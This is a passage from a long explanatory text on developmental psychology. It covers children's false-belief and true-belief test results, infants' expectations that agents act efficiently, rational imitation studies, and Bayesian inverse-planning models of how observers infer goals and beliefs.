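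Wellman and colleagues argued that if the test hides what young children understand, making it easier should help the youngest most and bring them above chance. But each of the four helpful changes worked about equally well at every age, and in a statistical model that combined the best versions of three of them, children under 40 months still didn't score reliably above chance. A 1995 experiment by Woolley came close to testing this directly. It included three of the helpful changes, and children averaging 39 months got 14 of 38 questions right.

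In another study in the meta-analysis, the child knows that a cup behind a screen is blue. Ellie, who can't see it, comes in and says she thinks the cup is white. The experimenter then asks whether Ellie thinks it is white or blue. Three-year-olds tended to answer "blue", although they could have passed by repeating what Ellie had just said. Memory problems or a long story are unlikely to explain this error, but a strong bias towards what the child knows to be true could.

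Bloom and German gave two arguments for abandoning the false-belief test as a test of mindreading. One is that passing takes more than mindreading. The child has to follow two characters, work out what Sally missed, remember both places and understand the question. Simplifying the story removes some of this work, but any false-belief test still requires the child to override the usually correct assumption that beliefs are true.

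They also pointed out that three-year-olds fail tests that don't involve beliefs. In the false-photograph test, someone photographs a scene and then changes the scene, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. In the screens test, a marble goes into a box and the experimenter hides the box behind a screen. In front of the screen, the child sees another marble go into a replica box and then move to a basket. Three-year-olds give the wrong answer when asked where the hidden marble is, although nobody in the test believes anything false. Older autistic children pass both tests but fail Sally and Anne, which suggests that the children tested have a specific problem with beliefs. We can't conclude the same about typical three-year-olds, because they fail all three tests.

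This weakens the argument from the meta-analysis. All 591 conditions asked about a false belief, so they all required the child to set aside what she knew to be true. The age curve could reflect a new concept of belief, a growing ability to set reality aside, or both. Wellman, Cross and Watson seem right that the difficulty doesn't come from one badly worded story, but that doesn't show which of these develops.

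Bloom and German also argue that there is more to mindreading than passing the test. In an experiment by O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf, with a parent either present or out of the room. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture to where it was if the parent had not seen what happened. These children are much too young to pass the test about Sally, but they seem to take account of what a parent knows. Toddlers also understand pretence and work out which object a speaker means by a new word.

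### Failing the easier test

In a true-belief test, Sally watches Anne move the marble, so she should look in the box. Experimenters first used this test to check that three-year-olds could follow the story, and three-year-olds pass it. Few researchers gave it to older children until the 2000s. They then found that children who had begun to pass the false-belief test were failing the true-belief test, saying that Sally would look in the basket.

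Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), in *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks*, tested 171 people, from three-year-olds to adults. On true-belief tasks, three-year-olds did better than chance, four- to six-year-olds did worse than chance, and ten-year-olds did better again. Children who scored high on false-belief tasks tended to score low on true-belief tasks.

The psychologist William Fabricius thinks this shows a flaw in the false-belief test. In his account, children between about four and six use perceptual access reasoning, which means they expect people to act successfully if they can see what is going on and to make a mistake if they can't. Sally has only two places to look, so a child who expects her to make a mistake gives the same answer as one who works out what she believes. In many true-belief stories, Sally leaves the room after the move and comes back. She can't see the marble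 when she returns, so a child using the rule expects her to look in the wrong place.

Adding a third place should separate the two explanations, since a child who only expects Sally to make a mistake has no reason to prefer the place where she left the marble. The evidence is mixed. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* (2020) describes four- and five-year-olds failing three-option tests, but also a replication in which children did well. The second Sally and Anne trial also had three places, and 23 of the 27 typical children passed it, which counts somewhat against Fabricius.

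Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy argue that five-year-olds fail the true-belief test because the question seems odd to them. An adult asks where Sally will look, when everyone present has just watched the marble go into the box. People seldom ask what someone believes unless that person might be wrong, so on their account the child suspects that she has missed something and picks the other answer. A three-year-old takes the question literally and points to the marble. This explains why true-belief scores fall as false-belief scores rise, since only a child who already understands that beliefs can be false would find the question odd. The account also fits their first two experiments, where Sally's counterpart came back before the move and watched it happen. The children still failed, although perceptual access reasoning should have given them the right answer.

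They then made the story more complicated. A toy ape and a toy horse both see a ball go into a box. The ape leaves, the horse watches the ball move to another box, and then the horse leaves too. When both return, the experimenter asks where each of them thinks the ball is. The ape is now wrong about this, so it makes sense to ask about the horse as well. Four-year-olds answered both questions correctly on about 69% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

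The account has had less success elsewhere. *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020) reports seven more experiments. Children had no trouble with an equally trivial question about where an object was in a photograph, so their difficulty seems to depend on the question being about somebody's point of view. Warning them that some questions were meant for babies helped, but only when the true-belief questions came first. Having someone who hadn't seen the events ask the question didn't help in any of three attempts. A story in which one character was first mistaken and then found out the truth didn't help either. That is hard for the account to explain, because the earlier mistake should have given the later question a point, as the ape's mistake did for the horse.

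Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. They separately varied how trivial the question was and the features that should prompt perceptual access reasoning, and both made a difference. The most informative condition had two characters, as with the ape and the horse, but kept the features that should make children answer wrongly if Fabricius is right. The children did well. Fabricius replied that averaging across ages obscured a difference, since the four-and-a-half-year-olds were at chance.

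Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) object in their reply, *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, that he included children who had failed a false-belief screening test. Among those who passed it, every age group got at least 75% right. This seems the better comparison because the puzzle is about children who pass, although Rakoczy and Schidelko grant that the analysis of this condition was exploratory. They also suggest, as a compromise, that four-year-olds have the concept of belief but sometimes fall back on the simpler rule.

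### What can we conclude from a pass or a failure?

A child who passes, and also answers the memory and reality questions correctly, can predict an action without relying only on her own knowledge of where the object is. If she is also right about a second character who saw the move, she isn't just expecting everyone who has been away to make a mistake. She could still be using the behaviour rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which gives the right answer for both characters.

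A child who passes may also have a less than adult grasp of belief. In one test, children learn that a die is also an eraser, and then a puppet called Heinz sees the die go into one box and an ordinary eraser into another. Four- to six-year-olds mostly say that Heinz doesn't know the die is an eraser, but when asked where he will look for an eraser, they choose the die's box about half the time. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, found that children stopped making this mistake if Heinz saw the die before the children learned it was also an eraser. The gap is therefore narrower than it first seemed, but a child who passes the Sally-Anne test may still give the wrong answer about Heinz.

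Failing the test supports a much weaker conclusion than passing it does. A child may fail because she has trouble following the story, understanding the question or ignoring what she herself knows. The true-belief results show that she can even fail by reading too much into the question. An experimenter can attribute the failure to a problem with beliefs only if the same child passes a matched test that doesn't involve beliefs, such as the false-photograph test.

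## Do infants expect movers to reach goals efficiently?

Infants can't follow a story about Maxi or Sally, so psychologists usually start by testing what they understand about goals. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) used circles on a screen to test whether one-year-olds expect a mover to stop taking a detour once the obstacle is gone, as with the chicken and the fence.

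### The circle that jumps

Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant* describes the procedure. Twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a rectangle and came to rest against a large circle. The experimenters repeated it until the infants habituated. They then removed the rectangle and showed two test events in random order. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went to the large circle in a straight line.

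The infants looked significantly longer at the jump. Their looking time didn't recover at all when the straight approach appeared, even though they had never seen it before. As with the swinging screen, a preference for novelty would have produced the opposite result.

Looking times are often harder to interpret than this. Dunn and Bremner (2016) found in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation* that six-month-olds looked longer when an experimenter secretly switched one object for another, but also when they merely saw a new object.

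The infants might still have found jumps more fun to watch, or preferred the movement they already knew. Gergely and his colleagues therefore showed a control group an animation in which the rectangle stood behind the small circle and blocked nothing, but the circle jumped anyway. These infants then saw the same two test events and looked at each for about as long. If infants simply liked jumps or familiar movements, both groups should have looked longer at the jump.

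According to Gergely, the control infants never saw a reason for the jump. A straight path was open the whole time, so they couldn't interpret jumping as an efficient way to reach the large circle and had no particular expectation about what the small circle would do next. Gergely and colleagues first described the infants who passed as taking the intentional stance. Gergely and Csibra later argued that the teleological stance is enough.

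But the control group doesn't rule out every simpler explanation. Those infants had already seen the circle jump over nothing, whereas the other group had only seen it jump over a rectangle. Infants in the other group might have learned that the circle jumps when a rectangle is in front of it, and so found a jump over empty space odd without considering whether it was efficient.

### Inferring what is hidden

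If infants understand how an action, a goal and an obstacle are related, they should be able to infer any one from the other two. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes two experiments that tested this in twelve-month-olds.

In one experiment, a ball jumped on its way to another ball, but a screen hid the space under the jump. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if the space was empty than if it held an obstacle. They had never seen this ball jump over anything, so they can't have learned from the animation that it jumps when there is a barrier. They might have learned at home that things that take a detour usually have something in their way, but they still had to use that knowledge to infer an object they couldn't see.

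The other experiment hid the goal. A large ball followed a small one, which slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers. The large ball was too big to fit, so it went round, and both left the screen before the large ball caught up. The experimenters then widened the gap. Infants looked longer if the large ball still went round than if it followed the small one through. Another group saw an ending in which the small ball stopped. These infants looked longer when the large ball travelled past the small one than when it stopped beside it.

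Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, raised the concern that a ball that keeps going may simply be more interesting to watch than one that stops. They repeated the test of the ending with twenty infants, controlling for the total amount of motion in the two endings and adding a condition in which the story did not begin with a chase. They replicated the original result.

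In *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999), nine-month-olds also passed the test with the jumping circle, but six-month-olds didn't. The paper also tested a popular idea, proposed by the psychologist David Premack, that infants attribute goals to anything that appears to move by itself. When Csibra and colleagues removed the signs that the shape was propelling itself, infants still expected it to take the efficient route. A further experiment ruled out the possibility that infants treated the shape as an agent only because another object in the display looked like one.

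Csibra and Gergely found that twelve-month-olds were more likely to attribute goals to shapes that started moving by themselves than to shapes that something else had launched. But infants still tended to attribute a goal to a launched shape if its path was efficient.

### Reaching for a bear

Researchers often cite the circle experiment alongside a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward. Infants watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Once the infants had habituated, Woodward swapped the toys. The person then reached either for the bear in its new place or for the ball, which was now where the bear had been. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached for the ball, although the arm moved as before. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when a rod about the size of the person's arm touched the toy instead.

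Woodward argues that simpler factors, such as the repeated contact between hand and toy, don't readily explain infants' responses in studies of this kind. The result suggests that infants attend more to what a person reaches for than to how her arm moves. But the study doesn't test whether infants expect people to reach efficiently, because both reaches are equally direct. Csibra points out that an infant could also pass by associating the hand with the bear, without understanding that the person reaches in order to get the bear.

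In an experiment by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville, twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy inside. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before than when it touched the other one, as though they expected it to go to the box that now held the toy it had taken out earlier. Infants showed no such expectation in a control condition where the toys sat in front of the boxes, so the hand could reach them without opening a box. They seem to have treated touching a box as a step towards the toy only if the toy was inside.

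Infants may expect efficient movement even when that movement is impossible for a human arm. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of this research, six- to eight-month-olds looked longer when a hand unnecessarily moved other objects out of the way than when an arm snaked around an obstacle in an anatomically impossible way.

These results don't show that infants predict each action before it happens. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* adapted Woodward's test so that the agent passed under a cover on its way to one of the objects. This let the experimenters record where infants looked for the agent to come out, as well as how long they looked at the result. The two measures gave different results. An infant who looks longer at the wrong outcome may have noticed that it was wrong only after seeing it.

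### What effort and danger reveal about value

If agents avoid unnecessary effort, the effort they make shows how much they want something. Suppose an agent will jump a low barrier to reach a blue target but turns back at a medium one. To reach a yellow target, it jumps the medium barrier and turns back only at a high one. The agent must value the yellow target more, because it jumped the medium barrier only for that target.

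In a 2017 study, Shari Liu and colleagues tested whether ten-month-olds make this inference. Infants watched the agent accept and refuse different jumps, then saw it choose between the two targets with nothing in the way. They looked longer when it chose the target it had worked less hard to reach. The experimenters got similar results with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different widths. They concluded that infants were tracking effort, because no single visual feature, such as path length, could explain all three results.

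However, an action that takes more effort always looks different in some way. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Dangerous Ground* by varying danger instead. Their agent jumped over trenches of the same width but different depths. It made the same movement each time and never fell, so the only difference was how far it would have fallen if it had missed.

In the first experiment, 32 thirteen-month-olds first watched a ball fall into each of three trenches. It stayed intact in the shallow one, broke into five pieces in the medium one and shattered into a hundred in the deep one. An agent then jumped the shallow trench to reach a blue target but refused to jump the medium one, and jumped the medium trench to reach a yellow target but refused to jump the deep one. When the trenches were gone and the agent could go to either target, infants looked for an average of 24.6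 seconds if it chose blue and 21.5 seconds if it chose yellow. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.039), but Liu and colleagues had not predicted its direction.

The researchers did predict the direction of the result in the next experiment, with thirty infants of the same age. This time the agent had to jump either a shallow or a deep trench to reach one of two identical targets. Infants looked for 26.5 seconds when it jumped the deep trench and 21.6 seconds for the shallow one. When a star drew their attention to each trench without an agent present, they looked longer at the shallow one, so a simple preference for looking at deep trenches doesn't explain the result.

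The infants could still have learned during the experiment to associate deep trenches with loud shattering noises. So Liu and colleagues tested another 42 infants, aged twelve to fifteen months, with a soft ball that bounced back into shape wherever it fell. These infants also expected the agent to take the safer jump. This makes a learned association a less likely explanation, although the soft ball did deform more in deeper trenches.

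Infants also expect pairs of agents to act efficiently. In *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, infants watched one shape push a ball through a gap in a wall so that another could take it to its final position. They expected the two shapes to keep their combined effort low, so in this case they weren't considering each shape's path separately.

Liu and colleagues gave the danger tests to 102 ten-month-olds, who did not pass consistently, though infants of that age had passed the tests about effort. The researchers suggest that experience of walking and falling may help older infants understand the danger. This raises the question of how much infants learn about other people's actions from their own.

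### Do infants have to reach before they understand reaching?

Three-month-olds can't yet grasp objects and usually fail Woodward's test with the bear and the ball, looking equally long at both reaches. In 2005, Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave infants of this age Velcro mittens that made toys stick to their hands. After practising with these "sticky mittens", the infants looked longer when a person reached for a different toy. Many psychologists concluded that infants learn what reaching is for by doing it themselves.

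*The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical appraisal of this work, also reports that six-month-olds who are good at reaching are better at predicting the goals of other people's reaches. But most studies of this link in early infancy are descriptive or correlational, and infants who reach well may be more advanced in other ways. Training studies are more informative because the experimenters decide which infants get the practice.

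In 2013, Amy Skerry, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke let three-month-olds use sticky mittens to pick up toys with no barrier in the way. They then showed the infants a person reaching over a barrier. The trained infants later looked longer at an inefficient reach, whereas infants without successful practice didn't. The practice is unlikely to have taught them that people reach around barriers, because they hadn't encountered any while wearing the mittens. Skerry and her colleagues suggested that the practice helped the infants identify the person's goal, and that infants already expected people to pursue goals efficiently.

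If that is right, other clues to the goal should also help infants. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) describes a 2019 study in which untrained three-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier to a ball. In some experiments, the ball changed colour and made a sound when she touched it. In another, her hand stopped short of the ball, which lit up by itself. When the barrier was gone, infants expected a direct reach only if her touch had seemed to cause the change. Six-month-olds had failed the test with the jumping circle, perhaps more because of the animations than because of their age.

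That still doesn't explain why three-month-olds fail Woodward's test. Woo and colleagues noticed that her display is ambiguous, because a person who always reaches for the bear on the left may want the bear or may want to touch whatever is on the left. Older infants seem to assume that people reach for particular objects, but three-month-olds may not favour either explanation. Woo and colleagues therefore varied what three-month-olds saw before the test, using objects that changed colour when the person touched them.

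| What the person reached for before the test | Infants | Looking at a reach for a different object | Looking at a reach to a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, always in the same place | 20 | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| One object, in two different places | 24 | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Two objects, always in the same place | 24 | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| Two objects in the same place, with a new arm movement at test | 24 | 9.3 seconds | 15.0 seconds |

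When the evidence suggested that the person's goal was an object, infants looked longer at a reach for a different object. When it suggested that the goal was a place, they looked longer at a reach to a different place, even if reaching the original place required a new arm movement. They didn't make these inferences when the person's hand fell passively onto the objects, which suggests they weren't only tracking where the colour changed.

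The groups were small, and because of the pandemic only the first was tested in the laboratory, while the rest watched at home. Even so, these infants had little chance to learn about reaching from their own successful reaches. Experience could still explain why older infants assume that a reach is for an object rather than a place.

Experience may matter more when the best way to do an action is less obvious. *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation* tested how preschoolers and adults responded to someone picking up a hammer to pound a peg. Some grips make the pounding awkward, and children this age often choose them. Measures of eye movements, pupil size and brain activity all showed that adults distinguished efficient from inefficient grips, but none showed that the preschoolers did. A one-year-old who expects a circle to take the shortest path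 doesn't necessarily know what is efficient in every situation.

### Copying a head touch

The experiments so far mostly rely on where infants look. In 2002, Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király instead studied what infants copy. An earlier study had found that fourteen-month-olds will copy an adult who leans forward and switches on a light with her forehead. In the 2002 version, the adult wrapped herself in a blanket. Some infants saw her hold it closed with both hands, which gave her a good reason to use her head, while others saw her with her hands free.

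A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands used their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. Gergely and his colleagues called this rational imitation. They thought that infants who saw her hands were busy understood why she had used her head and used their own hands to get the same result, while infants who saw her hands were free assumed that using her head had some advantage.

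This claim is more complicated than the one about the circle. Infants who saw the circle jump for no reason seem not to have treated the jump as a way of reaching a goal, whereas those who saw the adult use her head for no obvious reason supposedly concluded that she must have had one. Perhaps infants are readier to assume that a person has a reason than that a circle does, especially when the person is showing them what to do, but the principle of rational action doesn't specify when they should assume this.

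In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) proposed that infants paid less attention to the head touch because the blanket distracted them. They let infants get used to seeing the blanket for five minutes before the demonstration. SciTechDaily reported that about 70% then copied the head touch, even though the adult's hands were occupied. If infants had been reasoning about why the adult used her head, getting used to the blanket should not have made them more likely to copy her. When Beisert and colleagues changed how eye-catching the surroundings were in the two original conditions, they found the opposite of what rational imitation predicts.

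Markus Paulus and colleagues offered another explanation in 2011. An infant who leans forward to touch something with her head usually has to support herself with her hands. The adult with free hands rested them on the table, so infants could match her movement to their own, but they couldn't easily do what the adult clutching a blanket did. The researchers tested 95 fourteen-month-olds in five conditions and found that imitation depended more on whether infants could match the movement than on whether it was efficient.

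These objections make the head-touch study weak evidence that infants evaluate efficiency. But they don't explain the looking-time results, because infants in the circles experiment had nothing to copy and both groups saw the same test events.

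## Do infants attribute desires and beliefs, or only goals?

Adults who watch the small circle jump over the rectangle tend to say that it wants to reach the large circle and thinks it can't go through the rectangle. Infants might interpret the scene in the same way, or they might consider only the jump, the rectangle and where the circle ends up. Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that infants' looking times can't show which interpretation they make. An infant who attributes a desire and a true belief to the circle expects the same path as one who attributes neither. Their case for the teleological stance therefore also depends on a more general argument about how explaining actions by goals relates to explaining them by desires and beliefs.

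### Which comes first?

Attributing goals and attributing desires and beliefs might be unrelated abilities. We explain both collisions and thoughts by their causes, but children don't necessarily learn about collisions and thoughts together. Csibra and Gergely find it implausible that the two abilities are unrelated, because people often work out what someone wants from what her action achieves. It would also be an odd coincidence that people who accept "To get to the other side" as an explanation of an action usually accept "It wanted to be on the other side" too.

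Alternatively, "goal" could be shorthand for a desire. Even infants who seem to explain the chicken's crossing by the goal of reaching the far side of the road would then be attributing to the chicken a desire to get there. A weaker version of this view is that infants already understand beliefs but have noticed that beliefs are usually true, so they save effort by relying on the facts instead of working out what someone believes. Csibra and Gergely have some sympathy for this and admit that their experiments don't rule it out. They reply that understanding goals requires less of an infant, because she only has to represent the world as she takes it to be and as it might become. In 1998 they also knew of no other evidence that infants under one understood minds.

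Infants might also understand intentions first, notice that actions usually end as people intended, and so learn to explain actions by how they end. Csibra and Gergely object that nine-month-olds pass the test with the jumping circle, whereas the earliest signs of mindreading Csibra and Gergely knew of came from two- and three-year-olds. They also point out that an infant who can't talk has few ways to discover what someone intends. The direction of gaze or movement isn't enough, so the infant would have to work out what the action would sensibly achieve, which already requires reasoning about goals.

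Csibra and Gergely conclude that children start by attributing goals and later extend the same reasoning to desires and beliefs. They compare this to the introduction of imaginary numbers, which let mathematicians take the square roots of negative numbers too. Attributing beliefs similarly lets a child apply the principle of rational action to pretence and mistakes. The child then has to learn when attributing beliefs is worth the extra work.

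Later findings have weakened the argument from timing most. Psychologists have reported that infants of five and six months, younger than those who passed the circle test in 1998, take account of what an agent can see. The point about discovering intentions is stronger, but it shows only that infants need to reason about goals to attribute desires, and they could still do both from the start.

### Would autistic children pass?

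Csibra and Gergely proposed a way to test whether attributing a goal to someone means attributing a desire. Autistic children often fail false-belief tests, so if understanding goals depends on mindreading, these children should also have trouble with the jumping-circle test. Csibra and Gergely expected them to pass, but nobody had yet done the experiment.

Researchers don't seem to have run that exact test since, though they have tried related ones. Csibra argued in 2003 that autistic people's understanding of goals was intact, citing two studies in which autistic people attributed goals to animated shapes as typical children did. Marsh and Hamilton (2011), however, wrote that few studies had directly examined whether autistic people understand others' goals and intentions.

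Later results are mixed. Marsh, Pearson and colleagues (2014) showed films of rational and irrational actions to twenty autistic adults and twenty non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. The autistic adults looked less at the hand and the goal whether or not the action was rational, so this doesn't show that they missed the difference between the two kinds of action. *Autism is associated with reduced ability to interpret grasping actions of others* reports that autistic participants had difficulty interpreting much simpler actions.

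In *Understanding goals and intentions in low-functioning autism*, Somogyi, Király and colleagues gave a version of the head-touch test to autistic children who didn't speak. According to a summary by Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, the fifteen children copied the adult's exact movements even when the adult had clearly slipped. But the dispute over the original head-touch study showed that imitation is a poor measure of whether a child understands efficiency.

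To show that a person can reason about goals while having trouble with beliefs, experimenters would have to find children who pass the circle test but fail a false-belief test. Even a clear pass on the circle test would not be enough, because many autistic people understand false beliefs. Children who passed only the circle test might still attribute desires to the circle, and so might typical infants.

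### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, provide a way to state exactly where the two accounts differ. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. In inverse planning, an observer starts with what an agent did and asks which goals or beliefs would have made it a good plan. For goals, the calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action, world) ∝ P(action | goal, world) × P(goal)

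The left side is the probability that the agent has a certain goal, given its action and its surroundings. It is proportional to how likely the agent would be to act that way if it had the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

The observer also needs to know how agents choose actions. Baker and his colleagues assume that agents usually take the cheapest route to their goal but sometimes don't:

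P(action | goal, world) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Here β measures how reliably the agent picks the option that takes the least effort. The agent chooses at random when β is zero and almost always picks that option when β is large.

Suppose the small circle can reach the large one by a straight path that takes 4 units of effort or by a jump that takes 6, and β is 1. Then exp(−4) is about 0.0183 and exp(−6) is about 0.0025, so the probability of a jump is 0.0025 / (0.0183 + 0.0025), or about 0.12. If a barrier blocks the straight path, the circle has to jump, so the probability is 1.

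Now suppose someone takes the barrier away while the circle is elsewhere. One observer bases her prediction on the actual world, as the teleological stance requires. There is no barrier, so she still gives the jump a probability of 0.12. Another observer bases her prediction on what the circle believes. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it believes the barrier is still there, so she gives the jump a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 0.91.

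| When the barrier disappeared | Probability of a jump, using the actual world | Probability of a jump, using the circle's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The circle saw it go | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The circle was away, and is 90% likely to think it is still there | 0.12 | 0.91 |

The two observers disagree only if the circle may have missed the change. In the 1995 experiment, infants had no reason to think it had, so on either account they should look longer at the unnecessary jump. The two accounts also lead to the same predictions in the tests where infants inferred a hidden obstacle or expected an agent to avoid a deep trench. We can learn a lot from these results about how infants reason about efficiency, but not whether they are using the agent's view of the world or their own.

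The equations also suggest why the control infants, who had watched the circle jump with nothing in its way, looked at both test events for about the same time. Repeated pointless jumps are evidence that the circle isn't heading for the large circle, or that it has a low β, meaning that cost has little effect on its choices. An observer who draws either conclusion has little reason to expect a straight path.

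An observer who considers beliefs can also use a strange action to infer what the agent thinks. Suppose she initially thinks there is only a 10% chance that the circle missed the barrier's removal. If the circle then jumps, she should raise this to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.12), or about 48%. *Perceptual teleology* suggests that adults may make a similar inference when they see someone reach straight for an object despite an obstacle, and realise that the person hasn't seen the obstacle.

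Baker and colleagues compared their model with the judgements of sixteen adults, who were told they would see aliens moving through simple mazes towards one of three objects. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each object was to be the alien's goal. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to one object. If the alien went around the wall instead, people rated that object less likely to be the goal, as the model predicts. The version of the model that best fitted the ratings assumed that aliens could occasionally change goals. It fitted them better than a simple rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards.

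But the model assumed that aliens could see the whole maze, so their beliefs matched the world. Baker and colleagues describe the teleological stance as the special case in which beliefs always match the world, and they left a formal model of unknown beliefs for later work. A good fit supports the claim that adults reason backwards from efficient plans, but it doesn't show that they attribute beliefs when they do so.

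Julian Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues developed a related account, the naive utility calculus, in which people assume that agents maximise their rewards minus their costs. In the 2017 study with the blue and yellow targets, for example, the cost of a medium jump must be less than the agent's reward from yellow but more than its reward from blue.

Liu and Spelke (2016) note that by age five, children attribute beliefs and desires to people by assuming that people plan in this way, but that the origins of this ability are still unclear. The reward in the equation could represent something the agent wants, or it could just be a number that the observer attaches to the target and uses to predict which barriers the agent will jump.

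### When does a goal become a desire?

Csibra suggests that attributing a desire to someone is useful when we have learned about the desire separately from the action we are watching and can use it to predict what the person will do next. For example, someone twisting a corkscrew into a wine bottle has the goal of opening it. If we know that he doesn't like wine, we can also predict that he will offer the wine to somebody else. Csibra argued in 2003 that none of the infant experiments on goals required an inference of this kind.

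Later studies come closer to showing that infants attribute desires and beliefs. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review the evidence in *Psychological reasoning in infancy* and make the most thorough case that infants attribute mental states. They argue that infants expect agents to act efficiently and also consistently, in line with their own goals, preferences and knowledge.

In some experiments, infants seem to learn something lasting about a person and use it in a new situation. For example, infants who see a person react happily to one toy and unhappily to another treat the first toy as the one she prefers. Nine- and thirteen-month-olds who watched someone slide several objects back and forth expected her to choose a new object that could slide rather than one that couldn't. Infants also expect a person to fetch her preferred toy even if getting the other toy would take fewer steps,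 at least when the difference is small.

Infants also treat preferences as belonging to particular people. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes an experiment in which thirteen-month-olds watched one person repeatedly choose an object over another. They looked longer if she then reached for the other object than if she reached for the same one. If somebody else reached, they looked equally long for either object.

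These findings show that infants do more than associate a hand with a bear, but they don't quite establish that infants attribute desires. I may know that one oven always heats to 180 degrees and another to 220 without thinking that either wants to. An infant could likewise keep track of which outcomes different people tend to bring about. Skerry and Spelke's 2014 study is harder to explain this way. Eight- and ten-month-olds looked longer if a circle frowned and cried after jumping an obstacle to reach its target than if it smiled and giggled. They connected the outcome with how the circle should feel about it, although they might have learned from experience that people tend to smile when they arrive somewhere.

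The same result can support opposite interpretations. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) showed infants an agent going around a wall to reach the only object present. When a second object appeared, the infants expected the agent to keep approaching the first. They did not expect this if the original detour was wider than the wall required. Hernik and Southgate concluded that infants can use the efficiency of an action to identify its goal without knowing what the agent prefers. Baillargeon and colleagues think infants infer from the agent's effort that it likes the object.

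### What the agent can see

Baillargeon and colleagues have better evidence from experiments in which the agent sees less than the infant does. The original teleological account holds that infants interpret an agent's actions using their own knowledge of the situation. If infants instead disregard something that the agent can't see, they must be keeping track of more than goals and physical facts.

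Luo and Baillargeon (2007), in *Do 12.5-month-old infants consider what objects others can see*, adapted Woodward's test with the bear and the ball. A woman faced the infant from behind two screens, one transparent and one opaque. Object A was on the infant's side of the transparent screen and object B was on the infant's side of the opaque one, so the infant could see both objects but the woman could see only A. She repeatedly reached around the transparent screen for A. Luo and Baillargeon then removed the screens and swapped the objects' positions, and the woman reached for one of them.

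Infants looked equally long whichever object the woman took. They do the same in Woodward's test when only one object is present at first, because a person who takes the only toy available hasn't shown that she prefers it. When both screens were transparent, infants looked longer if the woman switched to B.

An infant might simply treat the opaque screen as an obstacle that made B harder to get. To test this, Luo and Baillargeon had the woman put B in front of the opaque screen herself before the reaching began. The screens and toys were in the same places as before, so she still couldn't see B and the screen was just as much in the way, but she knew B was there. Infants now looked longer when she reached for B at the end, as though they had concluded she preferred A.

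Under inverse planning, what the woman knows should affect what an infant infers from her choices. Suppose the infant initially considers two possibilities equally likely: the woman prefers A and will always take it, or she has no preference and picks at random among the objects she knows about. If she knows about both objects and takes A four times in a row, the chance of her doing so without a preference is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The probability that she prefers A therefore rises from 50% to 16/17, or about 94%. If she knows only about A, she would take it every time with or without a preference, so the probability stays at 50%. An observer who considered only which objects were present, and not which ones she knew about, would arrive at 94% in both cases.

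Baillargeon and colleagues describe two later studies that extended the finding to six-month-olds. In one, Kim and Song measured anticipatory looking. Infants looked ahead to A if the person had known about both objects, but not if she had been unaware of B. So they seem to have used what she knew to predict her action, not only to evaluate it afterwards.

An agent's knowledge can also affect what counts as efficient. In a 2013 experiment by Scott and Baillargeon, a person watched someone put two identical toys under covers, one transparent and one opaque. A small screen hid the transparent cover from the sixteen-month-old infants watching, so they couldn't see either toy. The person could reach both toys equally easily, but the infants expected her to take the one she could see. If the infants had considered only physical effort, they would have had no reason to expect her to take one toy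 rather than the other.

### Do these infants understand seeing?

Csibra had explained infants' responses to gaze differently, proposing that infants have a separate system for following looks and points. This system prompts them to search in a certain direction when someone seems to be communicating. An infant can follow a look without understanding that the person sees anything. For example, nine-month-olds will follow a pointing finger but don't necessarily connect it with the object it points to. Csibra thought that this system and the one for goals worked independently in the first year, and that children combined them into an understanding of minds in the second year.

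Experiments by Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, fit this fairly well. Infants of twelve and thirteen months watched a faceless, furry brown object beep in reply to an experimenter. If he had clapped his hands at it playfully, infants later turned in the direction it turned. They didn't if he had clapped two sticks together with a neutral expression, although the object had beeped in the same way. Beier and Carey think infants infer that the object is an agent with attention of its own when they see it take part in a social interaction. But Csibra could say that the interaction triggers the tendency to follow the object's direction.

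The screen experiments are a bigger problem for Csibra. The woman isn't trying to tell the infant anything, and the infant has to combine what the woman can see with what she reaches for. If six-month-olds do this, the two systems are less independent in the first year than he proposed.

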